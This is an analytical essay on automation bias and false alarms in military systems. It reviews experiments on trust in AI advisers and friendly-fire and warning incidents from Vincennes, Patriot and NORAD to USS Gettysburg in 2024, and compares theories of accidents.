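*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. It tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own military or to an adversary.

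After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten aircraft. They had either ten or seven seconds for each, and some features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, participants received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was correct.

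People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The main finding is that the chance of changing an answer after AI advice varied with people's scores on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance was 20 percent for people with the lowest scores, 25 percent in the middle of the range and 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. On this view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some background trust it too much, and those with the most background come closest to relying on it appropriately.

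The pattern is real but modest, and its interpretation is open to question. The simpler statistical models explain at most 2 percent of the variation in whether people changed their answers. A changed answer is also not necessarily an error, because half of the advice was correct. Participants would have done best to ignore advice that unreliable, but they had no way of knowing how unreliable it was. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5, so most of them could hardly do the task, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser who might know better.

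Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis focused on the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to check the answer themselves.

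The cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, while testing made almost no difference to the public.

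Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, averaging 77 percent in the practice rounds compared with the public's 52 percent, and adjusting for a practice score based on five pictures only partly corrects for this. The public had also taken part in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people. In addition, the cadets' result is based on only 20 changes to a wrong answer. It is still encouraging that people who could do the task and knew something about AI usually kept a correct answer when the AI contradicted it.

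Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice, but this figure is doubtful. Each of the 702 members of the public had five easier rounds, and about four rounds in nine included AI advice, which makes about 1,560 trials with advice. That is close to the 1,592 trials they counted, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, even though the paper describes an analysis limited to disagreements. If so, participants who answered correctly and kept their answer after the AI agreed were counted as rejecting correct advice. The experiment therefore does not show that ignoring good advice is the more common error.

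### Ignoring warnings that are correct

People sometimes ignore correct warnings, often because they have seen many false alarms. This is called the *cry-wolf effect*, and it often arises because designers set an alarm threshold without considering the base rate. If a sensor's alarms were real only about once in 1,050 times, as in the earlier example, its operators would learn to disregard them. An operator who ignored every alarm would be right 99.9 percent of the time but would miss the one real attack.

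The identification experiments provide little evidence about this effect, because participants received no feedback after the practice rounds and so could not learn that an adviser was unreliable. The experiments instead measured attitudes that participants already had. Respondents who trusted AI least changed their answers least often, and the information about testing made little difference to them. If operators of a warning system came to distrust it that much, assurances that engineers had fixed it might not restore their trust.

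Skitka's results suggest that moderate suspicion is useful, since students who thought the aid was less accurate made fewer mistakes. Petrov's distrust of his satellites likewise helped him reach the right answer.

Strategic Air Command showed no sign of the cry-wolf effect in June 1980. Its crews started their engines in response to a false alarm on June 3 and did so again on June 6. A rule that requires a response to every warning can keep people from ignoring warnings, but it is tolerable only when the response, like starting an engine, takes little effort and can be reversed.

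### The Navy's research after Vincennes

The attack on Stark and the shootdown of Flight 655 led the US Navy to begin the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research program. It used a laboratory with six workstations that simulated the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. The participants included experienced Navy officers, and the scenarios resembled conditions in the Gulf, so the program is more relevant to Vincennes than most experiments on students.

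Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, found in baseline tests that existing systems did not serve experienced decision makers well. The scenarios were intense peacekeeping operations close to shore, where a crew must pick out a threat among neutral traffic. This finding supports Admiral Crowe's call for more human engineering in the Aegis displays. If experienced officers struggled with the equipment in a laboratory, the confusion on Vincennes cannot have been due only to its crew.

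The researchers then built a prototype set of displays with six parts, based on two ways experienced people make decisions. They may recognize a situation as similar to a familiar one and do what usually works, or they may construct an explanation that accounts for the evidence. In *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly describe the program's purpose as applying recent work on decision theory and human-computer interaction to decision aids. Unlike the altitude readouts on Vincennes, the displays were meant to combine data so that officers had less to remember and work out for themselves.

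Helping people construct explanations can also reinforce a wrong one. The Vincennes crew already believed that an F-14 was attacking them. An aid would have helped them only if it had made the contrary evidence, such as the aircraft's climb and civilian transponder code, at least as prominent as that explanation.

The program also developed an interactive course, described by McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, that sailors could take on board at their own pace. It covered both the facts and the procedures needed for tactical decisions. The Navy wanted more training at sea because it had smaller budgets, smaller crews and more operations overseas.

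The program reported that training and decision aids each improved the performance of combat teams in its first seven years, and that it spent the next two years testing them together. This evidence is stronger than interviews or accident reports, but it comes from the people who designed the aids and courses. Simulated scenarios also cannot show whether the improvements would prevent an error as rare as shooting down an airliner.

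Later work by Cummings and colleagues shows how hard it is to decide how much detail a display should show. They gave military personnel two displays for assigning missiles to missions. The users found that the detailed display created too much work, while the simpler graphical one did not give them enough information to fully understand the problem.

### When a human in the loop helps

The usual remedy for machine errors is to keep a "human in the loop", a person who must approve an action or can stop it. How much this helps depends on how much more often the person approves real alarms than false ones. A person who approves half of each halves the number of mistaken shots but also misses half of the attacks. Engineers could have achieved the same result by making the software fire less often.

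The table applies some of the experimental results to the sensor for which about 1 in 1,050 alarms is real. It assumes that each check passes 95 percent of real alarms. For checks by people, it uses the rate at which they followed wrong advice as the share of false alarms passed.

| Check on the alarm | False alarms passed | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 percent | 1 in 1,050 |
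| Skitka's students | 65 percent | 1 in 720 |
| Young members of the public | 18 percent | 1 in 200 |
| West Point cadets | 8 percent | 1 in 90 |
| A second, independent sensor | 0.1 percent | about 1 in 2 |

Nobody measured these rates on missile warnings, so the table indicates only rough magnitudes. Even so, the gap between the people and the second sensor is very large. A person who sees only the computer's data can add some judgment, but checking a separate source adds much more. In November 1979, officers could check the direct sensor feeds. The crew that shot down the Tornado had almost nothing else to consult.

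Trained crews in real operations might do better or worse than the participants in these experiments. Training and motivation should help, and the cadets did better than the public. But errors were far more common in the experiments than in a mature system. Skitka's aid was wrong in 12 percent of events, and the AI adviser was wrong in half of its recommendations. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that crews who rarely see an error will be worse at catching one. This probably applies to Patriot operators whose training gave them little experience of false classifications.

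Nuclear warning is different because every alarm of an attack so far has been false. An officer who sees one has good reason to doubt it from the start, so the experiments probably overstate how readily the officer would believe it. The officer may also be more likely to dismiss a real attack than the experiments suggest.

An organization's rules can also defeat the purpose of having a person supervise the system. Kahn and colleagues point out in the West Point study that if standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors are not due to the operator's own automation bias. The Army's instruction to trust Patriot was a rule of this kind, and teaching operators about bias would have done little good while it remained in force.

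The system's default when the crew does nothing also matters. A Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires at a friendly aircraft only if the crew approves a wrong classification, an error of commission, whereas in automatic mode it fires if the crew merely fails to stop it, an error of omission. In Skitka's second experiment, the lesson about automation bias reduced errors of commission, but nothing she tried reduced errors of omission. A veto is therefore a weaker safeguard than a requirement for approval, especially when the crew has about 15 seconds to use it.

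## Explanations compared: unavoidable accidents, reliable organizations and software design

An operator with 15 seconds to stop a launch depends on decisions that other people made, often years earlier. Engineers chose what the screen would show, and commanders chose the firing mode and the training. Three theories of accidents disagree about which of these decisions matter most and whether better ones could have prevented the accidents. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) compares the three theories using the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, proposed one of the three, so his conclusions need checking.

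### The theories and their predictions

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow set out *normal accidents theory*, which concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, many parts interact in ways that neither designers nor operators can fully foresee. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly that a small fault can spread before anyone stops it. Perrow argued that tight coupling requires central control, while complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgment. Because no organization can fully do both, he concluded that some accidents are unavoidable. He called them "normal" because they are inherent to the system, even if they are rare.

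*High reliability theory* grew out of studies of organizations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as the crews of the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. Its supporters think that training, redundancy and a culture of safety can make up for complexity. In such organizations, people defer to whoever knows most, study small failures closely, and move authority between headquarters and the front line as the situation requires. Experienced operators may bypass a procedure when following it would make things worse.

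Ding's *software development lifecycle theory* places the decisive errors earlier, during development. The US military has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which officials write the requirements, contractors design and build to them, and operators try the product only near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. Ding expects this method to produce awkward displays and controls, hazards that nobody discovers because the developers don't know how crews will use the system, and known hazards that nobody repairs.

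| Theory | Where accidents originate | What an investigator should find | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal accidents | The structure of the system | Small faults that combined in a way nobody foresaw | A known fault with an available repair |
| High reliability | The organization that operates it | Poor training, ignored expertise, lessons not learned | Skilled, well-run crews making the same errors |
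| Software lifecycle | Specification and purchase | A hazard that users could have pointed out during design | A hazard that users could not have anticipated |

All three explanations are easy to fit to an accident after it has happened. Perrow's theory does not predict when an accident will happen, and supporters of high reliability theory can always say that any organization that had an accident was not highly reliable. Any flaw in finished software must have arisen during development, so Ding has to show that consulting users would have removed it.

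### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

The best evidence for Ding's theory comes from a missed missile rather than a false alarm. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud that hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Army investigators blamed a timing error in software written by Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor. The longer the computer ran without a restart, the less precisely it tracked incoming missiles.

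Tiny timing errors matter because the targets move fast. If a clock is wrong by one part in a million, it will be off by 0.36 seconds after 100 hours, and a missile traveling at 1.5 km per second will be 540 meters from its calculated position. Restarting the computer would clear the accumulated error.

Technical specialists knew about the problem and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Perrow's theory explains little here because the specialists understood the cause and had a repair. Ding also argues that a better Army culture or structure could not have prevented the failure, but this argument goes too far. Crews could have restarted their computers on a schedule if someone had told them to, and an organization that studied small failures might have asked how long the computers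 were running. The people who maintained the software and the people who used it did not know enough about each other's work, though either group could have found out.

### Aegis and the missing altitude arrow

Ding's main source on Aegis is Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at RCA, which won the main Aegis contract in 1969. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system. In the mid-1970s he pushed for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, which could have contradicted the reports that Flight 655 was descending. He told Ding that he ended up "literally screaming at my boss." By his account, RCA sent the Navy a requirements document, and the Navy responded with a single meeting of a few hours.

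Jaffe also gave Ding the managers' reasons, some of them good. The display had little space, operators already risked having too much information, and the shape of the radar's beam could distort the calculation. An indicator that wrongly showed a descent might have been worse than none. Jaffe's supervisor said that the Navy had never asked for one. Jaffe thought this was because the Navy officers managing the project had never operated such systems.

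He was recalling an argument almost 50 years later, knowing what had happened since, so hindsight may have shaped his account. But Admiral Crowe asked for much the same display after the shootdown, and evidence gathered before it also suggests that Aegis testing was weak. Congress's auditors published a report three weeks after the shootdown, but they had finished the interviews for it in March 1988, so hindsight can't have shaped the interviews. According to Ding, the auditors found that crews in Aegis trials could work out the direction, timing and type of the coming threat. For instance, crews could tell that a test was about to begin when aircraft left the area. Such trials could not show how a crew would treat an ambiguous aircraft in a confusing situation.

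One promising piece of evidence for Perrow's theory in the Vincennes case is that the airliner's track number was reassigned to a distant strike aircraft within five minutes. If that misled anyone, a rule for sharing tracks between ships combined with a busy crew's memory in a way that nobody intended. Ding answers that the risk was well established, citing an interview with Nancy Roberts, who supervised Dotterway's thesis. Ding adds that the software should at least have alerted operators when it changed a number. If the risk was well established, the accident was foreseeable even though the exact sequence of events was not.

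Ding gives too little weight to how Rogers ran his team when he argues that even the best-trained crew could have struggled with Aegis data in combat. Rogers had moved his best air defense officers away from the air defense consoles, and an officer's correct guess of "possible COMAIR" had no effect. Operators on Sides identified the airliner correctly, although they were not fighting gunboats at the time. High reliability theorists would emphasize each of these facts. A better display might not have helped the officer responsible for the ship's tactical picture, who disliked computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes, according to a Newsweek report that Ding himself repeats.

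The display made the altitude error easy to make, and nobody caught it because of how the team was organized. Fogarty's inquiry closely examined only the team's organization. By Ding's count, its 153-page report mentions Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. Military boards of inquiry usually consist of operators, and Ding argues that they avoid implicating the senior officials who bought the equipment.

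### Patriot in 2003

The Tornado shootdown fits Ding's theory fairly well. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it. Pilots knew that Patriot radars often locked on to them. Government auditors had said as early as 1983 that the Army had gone ahead with production even though tests had identified major problems. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel because it had already spent the money.

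However, the theory does not cover two of the causes, the Tornado's faulty transponder and the battery's missing Mode 1 codes, because neither had anything to do with how Raytheon wrote software. Much of Ding's evidence on Patriot also comes from Hawley, whose studies already support the same conclusion, so that evidence is not independent confirmation.

Ding concedes that the F-18 shootdown is closer to a normal accident. He follows an explanation that the physicist Theodore Postol offered in 2004 as an informed guess. When several Patriot radars were close together and tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track. The jet would then have caused the false track, so this explanation does not depend on the coincidence in Hawley's version. Testing a single battery could not have revealed such interference.

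The final step fits Perrow's theory even better. As a precaution, commanders had kept the launchers on standby in automatic mode, so an order to prepare them caused them to fire. No engineer had specified that arrangement, and the officer who gave the order did not foresee its effect.

Ding's remedy, building software in short cycles with constant feedback from users, may also be unsuitable for these systems. His one success story is the Air Force's planning software for the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. It began to fail under the load, and its developers repaired it within 12 hours with advice from the people using it. But a fault there would have stranded an aircraft without fuel, not killed an allied crew, and the developers could repair it because the failure was obvious. A Patriot battery, by contrast, may run for months before it misclassifies an aircraft. Ding himself doubts that continuous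 changes are appropriate for nuclear command systems.

High reliability theory's advice to let experienced operators work around bad procedures has a similar difficulty, because workarounds depend on how well the operators know the system. The commander of the destroyer USS John S. McCain regularly ran its navigation system in a backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of the automatic functions. The backup mode removed safeguards, and ten sailors died when the ship collided with a tanker in 2017.

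The Soviet alarm of 1983, which Ding does not discuss, is a more encouraging example. Sunlight, cloud and a satellite's position probably combined in a way the software's designers had not allowed for, much as Perrow would expect. Petrov doubted the alarm because he had helped install the control center and debug its computer. As a user, he had taken part in development, as Ding recommends, and he trusted his own expertise over the computer's reliability rating, as high reliability theory recommends. The organization around him set a worse example, if he was right that its investigators wanted a scapegoat.

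### NORAD's computers

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan applied the two older theories to nuclear weapons. He used American archives to uncover a history of near-catastrophes with bombers and warheads, and he treated the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as normal accidents.

Ding uses the November 1979 false alarm as his own brief illustration of Perrow's theory. He wrongly writes that the United States "initiated retaliation measures"; according to Brown's memorandum, no nuclear force went to a higher alert. Ding also states that someone inserted data from a training tape, but NORAD's investigators never established this.

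His source for the cause is an official history by the Aerospace Defense Command, the American part of NORAD, which describes two coincidences. A circuit at a ground station failed briefly just as the simulated data entered the system. The last block of live messages had also carried the sequence number 001, and the first block of simulated data carried 002, so the computer presumably processed the simulation as the next item in the live stream. NORAD's own tests never reproduced the failure, so the coincidences are at best a plausible reconstruction. If they were certain, the failure would be a good example of a normal accident.

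Even if they happened, they mattered only because NORAD was testing software on the live warning system, a hazard anyone could have recognized. GAO called the November and June failures preventable, but expected sensors to keep misidentifying harmless objects as missiles because nobody can build a system that covers every exception.

GAO's findings support the part of Ding's theory that covers how officials specify and design a system. The audit found no link between the false alarms and the acquisition process, but Congress had asked mainly about the laws and regulations for buying computers, a narrower subject than Ding's. NORAD's commander asked the Air Force three times to put the program's managers near Cheyenne Mountain, without success. A review group recommended a single contracting manager in 1977, but the Air Force division in charge rejected the idea. In testimony to Congress,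 GAO blamed NORAD's computer problems on poor planning and on an attempt to "force-fit user requirements to a particular type of equipment." The Air Force had accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first of the false alarms.

The two sets of false alarms came from different parts of that system, which allows a rough test of Ding's explanation. A contractor wrote the software for the communications segment, which sent out the false messages of June 1980. Its message format and missing checks are the kind of flaw Ding expects when developers are remote from users. But military and civilian staff did most of the programming for the segment that displayed the simulated attack in November 1979. That segment failed even though its developers and users belonged to the same organization. Lack of money for a separate test computer explains that alarm better than the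 distance between programmers and officers.

The theories are largely compatible, because careless purchasing can produce the complexity that Perrow took as his starting point. Some of that complexity can also be removed, which makes the accidents it causes avoidable. Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* asks whether the Pentagon would be willing to strip unnecessary complexity out of its most crucial nuclear systems, and argues that poor management causes major losses as much as faulty technology does. NORAD's line test, for example, was a precaution that created a new way to fail, as Perrow would predict, but NORAD removed the danger by changing the format of a message.

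### What a contained false alarm proves

Officials and their critics drew opposite lessons from these alarms. In the memorandum that Odom forwarded in November 1979, Brown told Carter that "the systems worked as designed" and corrected errors before they could cascade dangerously. He admitted that people had made mistakes and that NORAD's computers still had bugs. Hart and Goldwater reached the same conclusion about the June 1980 alarms. In their view, "the total system worked properly" because people had correctly evaluated the false information that the electronics produced. They denied that the country had been anywhere near nuclear war.

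According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argued that the same errors could have turned out much worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or relations had been in crisis. Officers might then have sent up the bombers or done something more dangerous. He thought the false alarms came from deeper faults in the design of the command system. Officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape, and so persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

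Sagan attributed the military organizations' problems to the limits of what any organization can achieve, not to incompetence. He wrote that they had performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected," in a passage Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

The number of contained alarms does little to settle this, so evidence from inside each incident is more useful. NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983 include six threat assessment conferences, none of which led to disaster. If each had carried a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all six would still have been 53 percent (0.9⁶). If the risk had been 1 in 1,000, the chance would have been 99.4 percent. The record is therefore less than twice as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. Ruling out a 1 in 10 risk at the usual 95 percent level would take 29 harmless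 alarms in a row.

One test of these explanations is whether a deliberate safeguard caught the error or a lucky feature of the fault revealed it. In November 1979 officers rejected a realistic false attack because the direct sensor feeds showed nothing. Engineers had provided those feeds for this kind of purpose, which supports Brown. In June 1980 the feeds helped again, but so did the randomness of the numbers displayed. Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the warning was that it showed only five missiles, which was pure luck.

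Sagan's point about Soviet missile tests concerns how often the direct sensor feeds would have failed to show that a warning was false. Officers held 1,622 missile display conferences in 1979. If each represented ten minutes of unusual sensor data, the sensors were detecting something unusual for about 3 percent of the year. A few test missiles could not have confirmed an attack by 1,400 missiles, but they might have seemed to confirm the two that first appeared on SAC's display on June 3. Any given computer error was unlikely to coincide with unusual sensor data, but with two or three errors a year, the chance of a coincidence over several decades was not remote.

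The time left after checking a warning also matters. Brown wrote that officers determined the November 1979 alarm was false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight minutes for NORAD to be confident that no attack was under way. Either figure would have left ample time before missiles from the Soviet Union arrived, but not before missiles from submarines close to the coast did.

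The danger of such a delay depends on what leaders intend to do with a warning. In the autumn of 1979, Odom argued against a new war plan option to launch missiles on electronic warning. According to the National Security Archive, he thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack. Bruce Blair later argued that this option weakened the older safeguard of confirming an attack before launching. Brown's confidence in human judgment was reasonable when the response to a warning was to start a bomber's engines, but it was much less reasonable if the response was to launch missiles.

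The record on learning is mixed. Brown told Carter in November 1979 that the possibility of a recurrence had been eliminated, but test data reached NORAD as if it were real twice the following March. Sagan criticized this kind of narrow repair. But the Pentagon also responded to the November alarm with the separate test facility, which it got approved in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. The corrections after June 1980 went further, changing the message format, the checks and SAC's rule. Less visible problems took longer to fix. GAO had called for better electrical power in Cheyenne Mountain in 1978, and GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported in 1985 that an uninterruptible supply would not be ready until November of that year.

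GAO's auditors took a position between Sagan's and Brown's. They testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions," which is nearer to Sagan's view. But they attributed the false alarms to a bad chip and lax test procedures, not to the deeper faults that Sagan saw.

Unannounced drills would give the most direct evidence. NORAD could feed realistic false attacks to officers at a duplicate command post, sometimes alongside a simulated Soviet missile test or political crisis, and record how often and how quickly they caught the error. If they did as well with the added test or crisis as without it, the results would favor Brown's argument. The officers would have to be unable to guess when a drill was coming, unlike the crews in the Aegis trials.

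## Whether the corrections held: later incidents with similar systems

Nobody has published results from drills like these, so the best available test of the corrections is how the systems performed afterwards. That evidence is uneven, since Navy investigators wrote 152 pages about one night in the Red Sea in 2024, but NORAD no longer releases its false alarm rates.

### American missile warning since 1980

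In September 1985 Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told a House subcommittee that NORAD had addressed the deficiencies behind the alarms of 1979 and 1980, but that "false events have not stopped." He gave no count and described no incident. By then NORAD had the separate test facility and new message checks that GAO had expected to prevent similar alarms. Both may have worked as intended while false events continued, because neither could stop a sensor from mistaking something harmless for a missile.

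The public record contains no later case of a simulated attack appearing on NORAD's live display, or of a corrupted message sending bomber crews to their aircraft. This is encouraging, but the record may be incomplete. The public did not learn of the May 28, 1980, alarm until 2012, and a similar alarm from the 1990s could still be secret. GAO also put its fuller assessment of the system in a classified report.

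Bowsher also reported that NORAD's computers and those at the other three command posts did not process data identically, so two posts could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognized this problem in 1980, but about half of the differences remained five years later. In June 1980, disagreement between the displays had helped officers recognize that the alarm was false. If displays can also disagree because their computers process data differently, disagreement is weaker evidence of a false alarm, and it could lead officers to doubt a warning of a real attack.

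The corrections of 1980 had to work for most of a decade on equipment that GAO had wanted replaced since 1978. NORAD had installed backup systems that could bypass its main computers, but it kept those computers, whose software was very difficult to change because it did not separate one function from another. The Pentagon told Congress in 1982 that it would replace the computers by 1987. By 1985 the date had slipped to 1992 at the earliest, and Bowsher complained that solutions "always seem to be a few years away." GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that after almost eight years of development, no phase of five modernization programs was operational. The Air Force had planned to spend more than $775 million on them through 1989 and needed at least another $535 million and five more years.

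The best-known American missile alarm since then came from outside the military system. On January 13, 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. According to the Federal Communications Commission, the recording used in the drill included the words "this is not a drill." Exercise material was also mistaken for a real attack in 1979, but this time a person made the mistake, in a civilian office with no sensor data to check.

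### Patriot after 2003

Of the three shortfalls that the Defense Science Board found, the armed services have done most about IFF and the shared air picture. They replaced Mode 4 with a newer encrypted mode, Mode 5. The Army also developed IBCS, a command network that combines tracks from different radars so that a battery does not have to rely on its own radar. The Army declared the network ready for initial use in 2023, twenty years after the shootdowns. A network like this might have attached the early warning aircraft's correct identification to Patriot's track of the F-18. It would have helped the Tornado only if another sensor had already identified the aircraft, because a transponder without power cannot reply in any IFF mode.

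Later software releases were meant to distinguish better between aircraft, cruise missiles and anti-radiation missiles. The automatic mode remains because crews have no more time to respond to ballistic missiles than they did in 2003.

Training improved less. The Army added advanced courses for selected Patriot operators, but the Pentagon's testing office reported in 2013 that training still did not prepare crews for complex engagements. The Army had also transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators shortly before one of the trials. The 2019 interviews by Drzymala and colleagues suggest the problem persisted.

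No official inquiry is publicly known to have blamed Patriot for shooting down another friendly crewed aircraft. The most serious allegation concerns a Ukrainian F-16 that crashed during a Russian missile attack in August 2024. A member of Ukraine's parliament said a Patriot had shot it down, but the claim is unconfirmed.

Fifteen Patriot engagements in a row without a mistake would be enough to reject, at the usual 95 percent level, the hypothesis that the system still makes mistakes in 18 percent of engagements. Patriots in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and elsewhere have fired far more than 15 times. Rejecting the 2003 rate of mistakes per flight is harder, since it would take about 61,000 flights through defended airspace without a mistake.

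The war with Iran that began in February 2026 is a more demanding test, because it mixed missiles, drones and friendly aircraft much as the Defense Science Board had predicted. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft reported lost or damaged by early October. It attributes three to friendly fire, all over Kuwait on one day. A fighter probably shot down all three. The list comes from open sources and leaves out allied aircraft, but if it is roughly complete, Patriot did much better than in 2003.

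Patriot did cause harm of another kind in that war. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair concluded with moderate to high confidence that an American-operated interceptor was passing over a residential neighborhood on March 9 when an explosion badly damaged homes. They think the interceptor's explosion caused most of the damage. Firing over a city carries this danger whether or not the system has classified its target correctly.

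### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

USS Gettysburg is an Aegis cruiser of the same class as Vincennes. In December 2024 it commanded air defense for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its accompanying ships, which were fighting the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. On the evening of December 21 (UTC), the carrier's jets attacked targets in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the jets to air defense.

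Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) uses the Navy's investigation to reconstruct what followed. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The two men in the first jet watched the missile climb and assumed it was aimed at a drone. When it turned toward them they ejected, and both survived. The second crew accelerated, and the missile fired at them passed one or two plane lengths behind their jet. Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

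Several sources of information that could have identified the jets were failing at once. The most detailed public account is The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*:

- **IFF.** The ship's equipment had failed intermittently during the deployment. It showed out-of-date replies, did not display Mode 5 replies, and did not match replies to the tracks that ships shared.
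- **Link 16.** This data link connects ships and aircraft, and lets friendly aircraft report their own positions. It had been unreliable for weeks and was down that evening from about 6 p.m. until just after 9.
- **The ship's radar.** Gettysburg had reduced its coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- **The early warning aircraft.** An E-2D overhead, whose job was to watch the airspace, had trouble with its own radar.

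People could have made up for some of this, but Gettysburg's crew had taken no part in planning the strikes. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the team in the combat information center did not understand when or how the jets would return. The watch also changed while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the incoming operators did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning. Some on the ship believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. The F/A-18s appeared on the screens as "unknown," and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

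The new watch did not know about the IFF fault, so the operators were probably treating a fault on their own ship as evidence about the aircraft. Suppose that 5 percent of friendly aircraft fail to answer an IFF query and that a missile never answers. If the equipment works, the lack of an answer raises by a factor of 20 the odds that the contact is a missile rather than a friendly aircraft. If the ship's own equipment is down, the ship gets no answer from anything, so the lack of one should not change the odds.

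The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly. Speed may have been one, since a jet coming in to land flies much slower than an anti-ship cruise missile. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the staff had identified an enemy missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

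Investigators put most of the blame on the cruiser's captain. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent," according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also found that people throughout the chain of command had failed to voice concerns and had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown partly to too little training with the rest of the group, poor cohesion across it, and a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not press their doubts. Gettysburg had operated with the group for only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A shortage of refueling ships had earlier cut a ten-day group exercise to two days.

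The Aviationist also writes that no mechanical failure contributed, which is hard to reconcile with its own list of malfunctions. The Navy may have meant that the captain could have known about the faults and allowed for them. Business Insider reported that early in the deployment the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system that let Gettysburg work with other ships, including to identify and track aircraft. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives, but many of the report's conclusions are blacked out, so it is hard to judge whether these measures are enough.

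### Gettysburg compared with Vincennes

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the crew expected | An unusual attack over the holiday weekend, possibly by an F-14 | More Houthi missiles and drones |
| What the crew fired at | An airliner they took for an F-14 | Two F/A-18s they took for cruise missiles |
| Sensor data | Correct altitude and civilian code available throughout | Radar coverage reduced, data link unreliable |
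| IFF error | A military reply, probably from another aircraft, became associated with the airliner | The ship's equipment did not reliably show friendly replies |
| Who had better information | Operators on USS Sides, and some of the ship's own crew | The pilots, and some of the strike group's staff |
| Who decided to fire | The captain | The captain |
| Official judgment of the captain | Prudent, given what he knew | Neither reasonable nor prudent |
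| Deaths | 290 | None |

The public accounts of Gettysburg do not mention a false report of descent or a reused track number, so the errors that Navy designers most needed to fix after Vincennes may be gone. But both crews had just been fighting, expected another attack, and interpreted an ambiguous contact as hostile. In both cases, people with better information did not get it to the captain in time.

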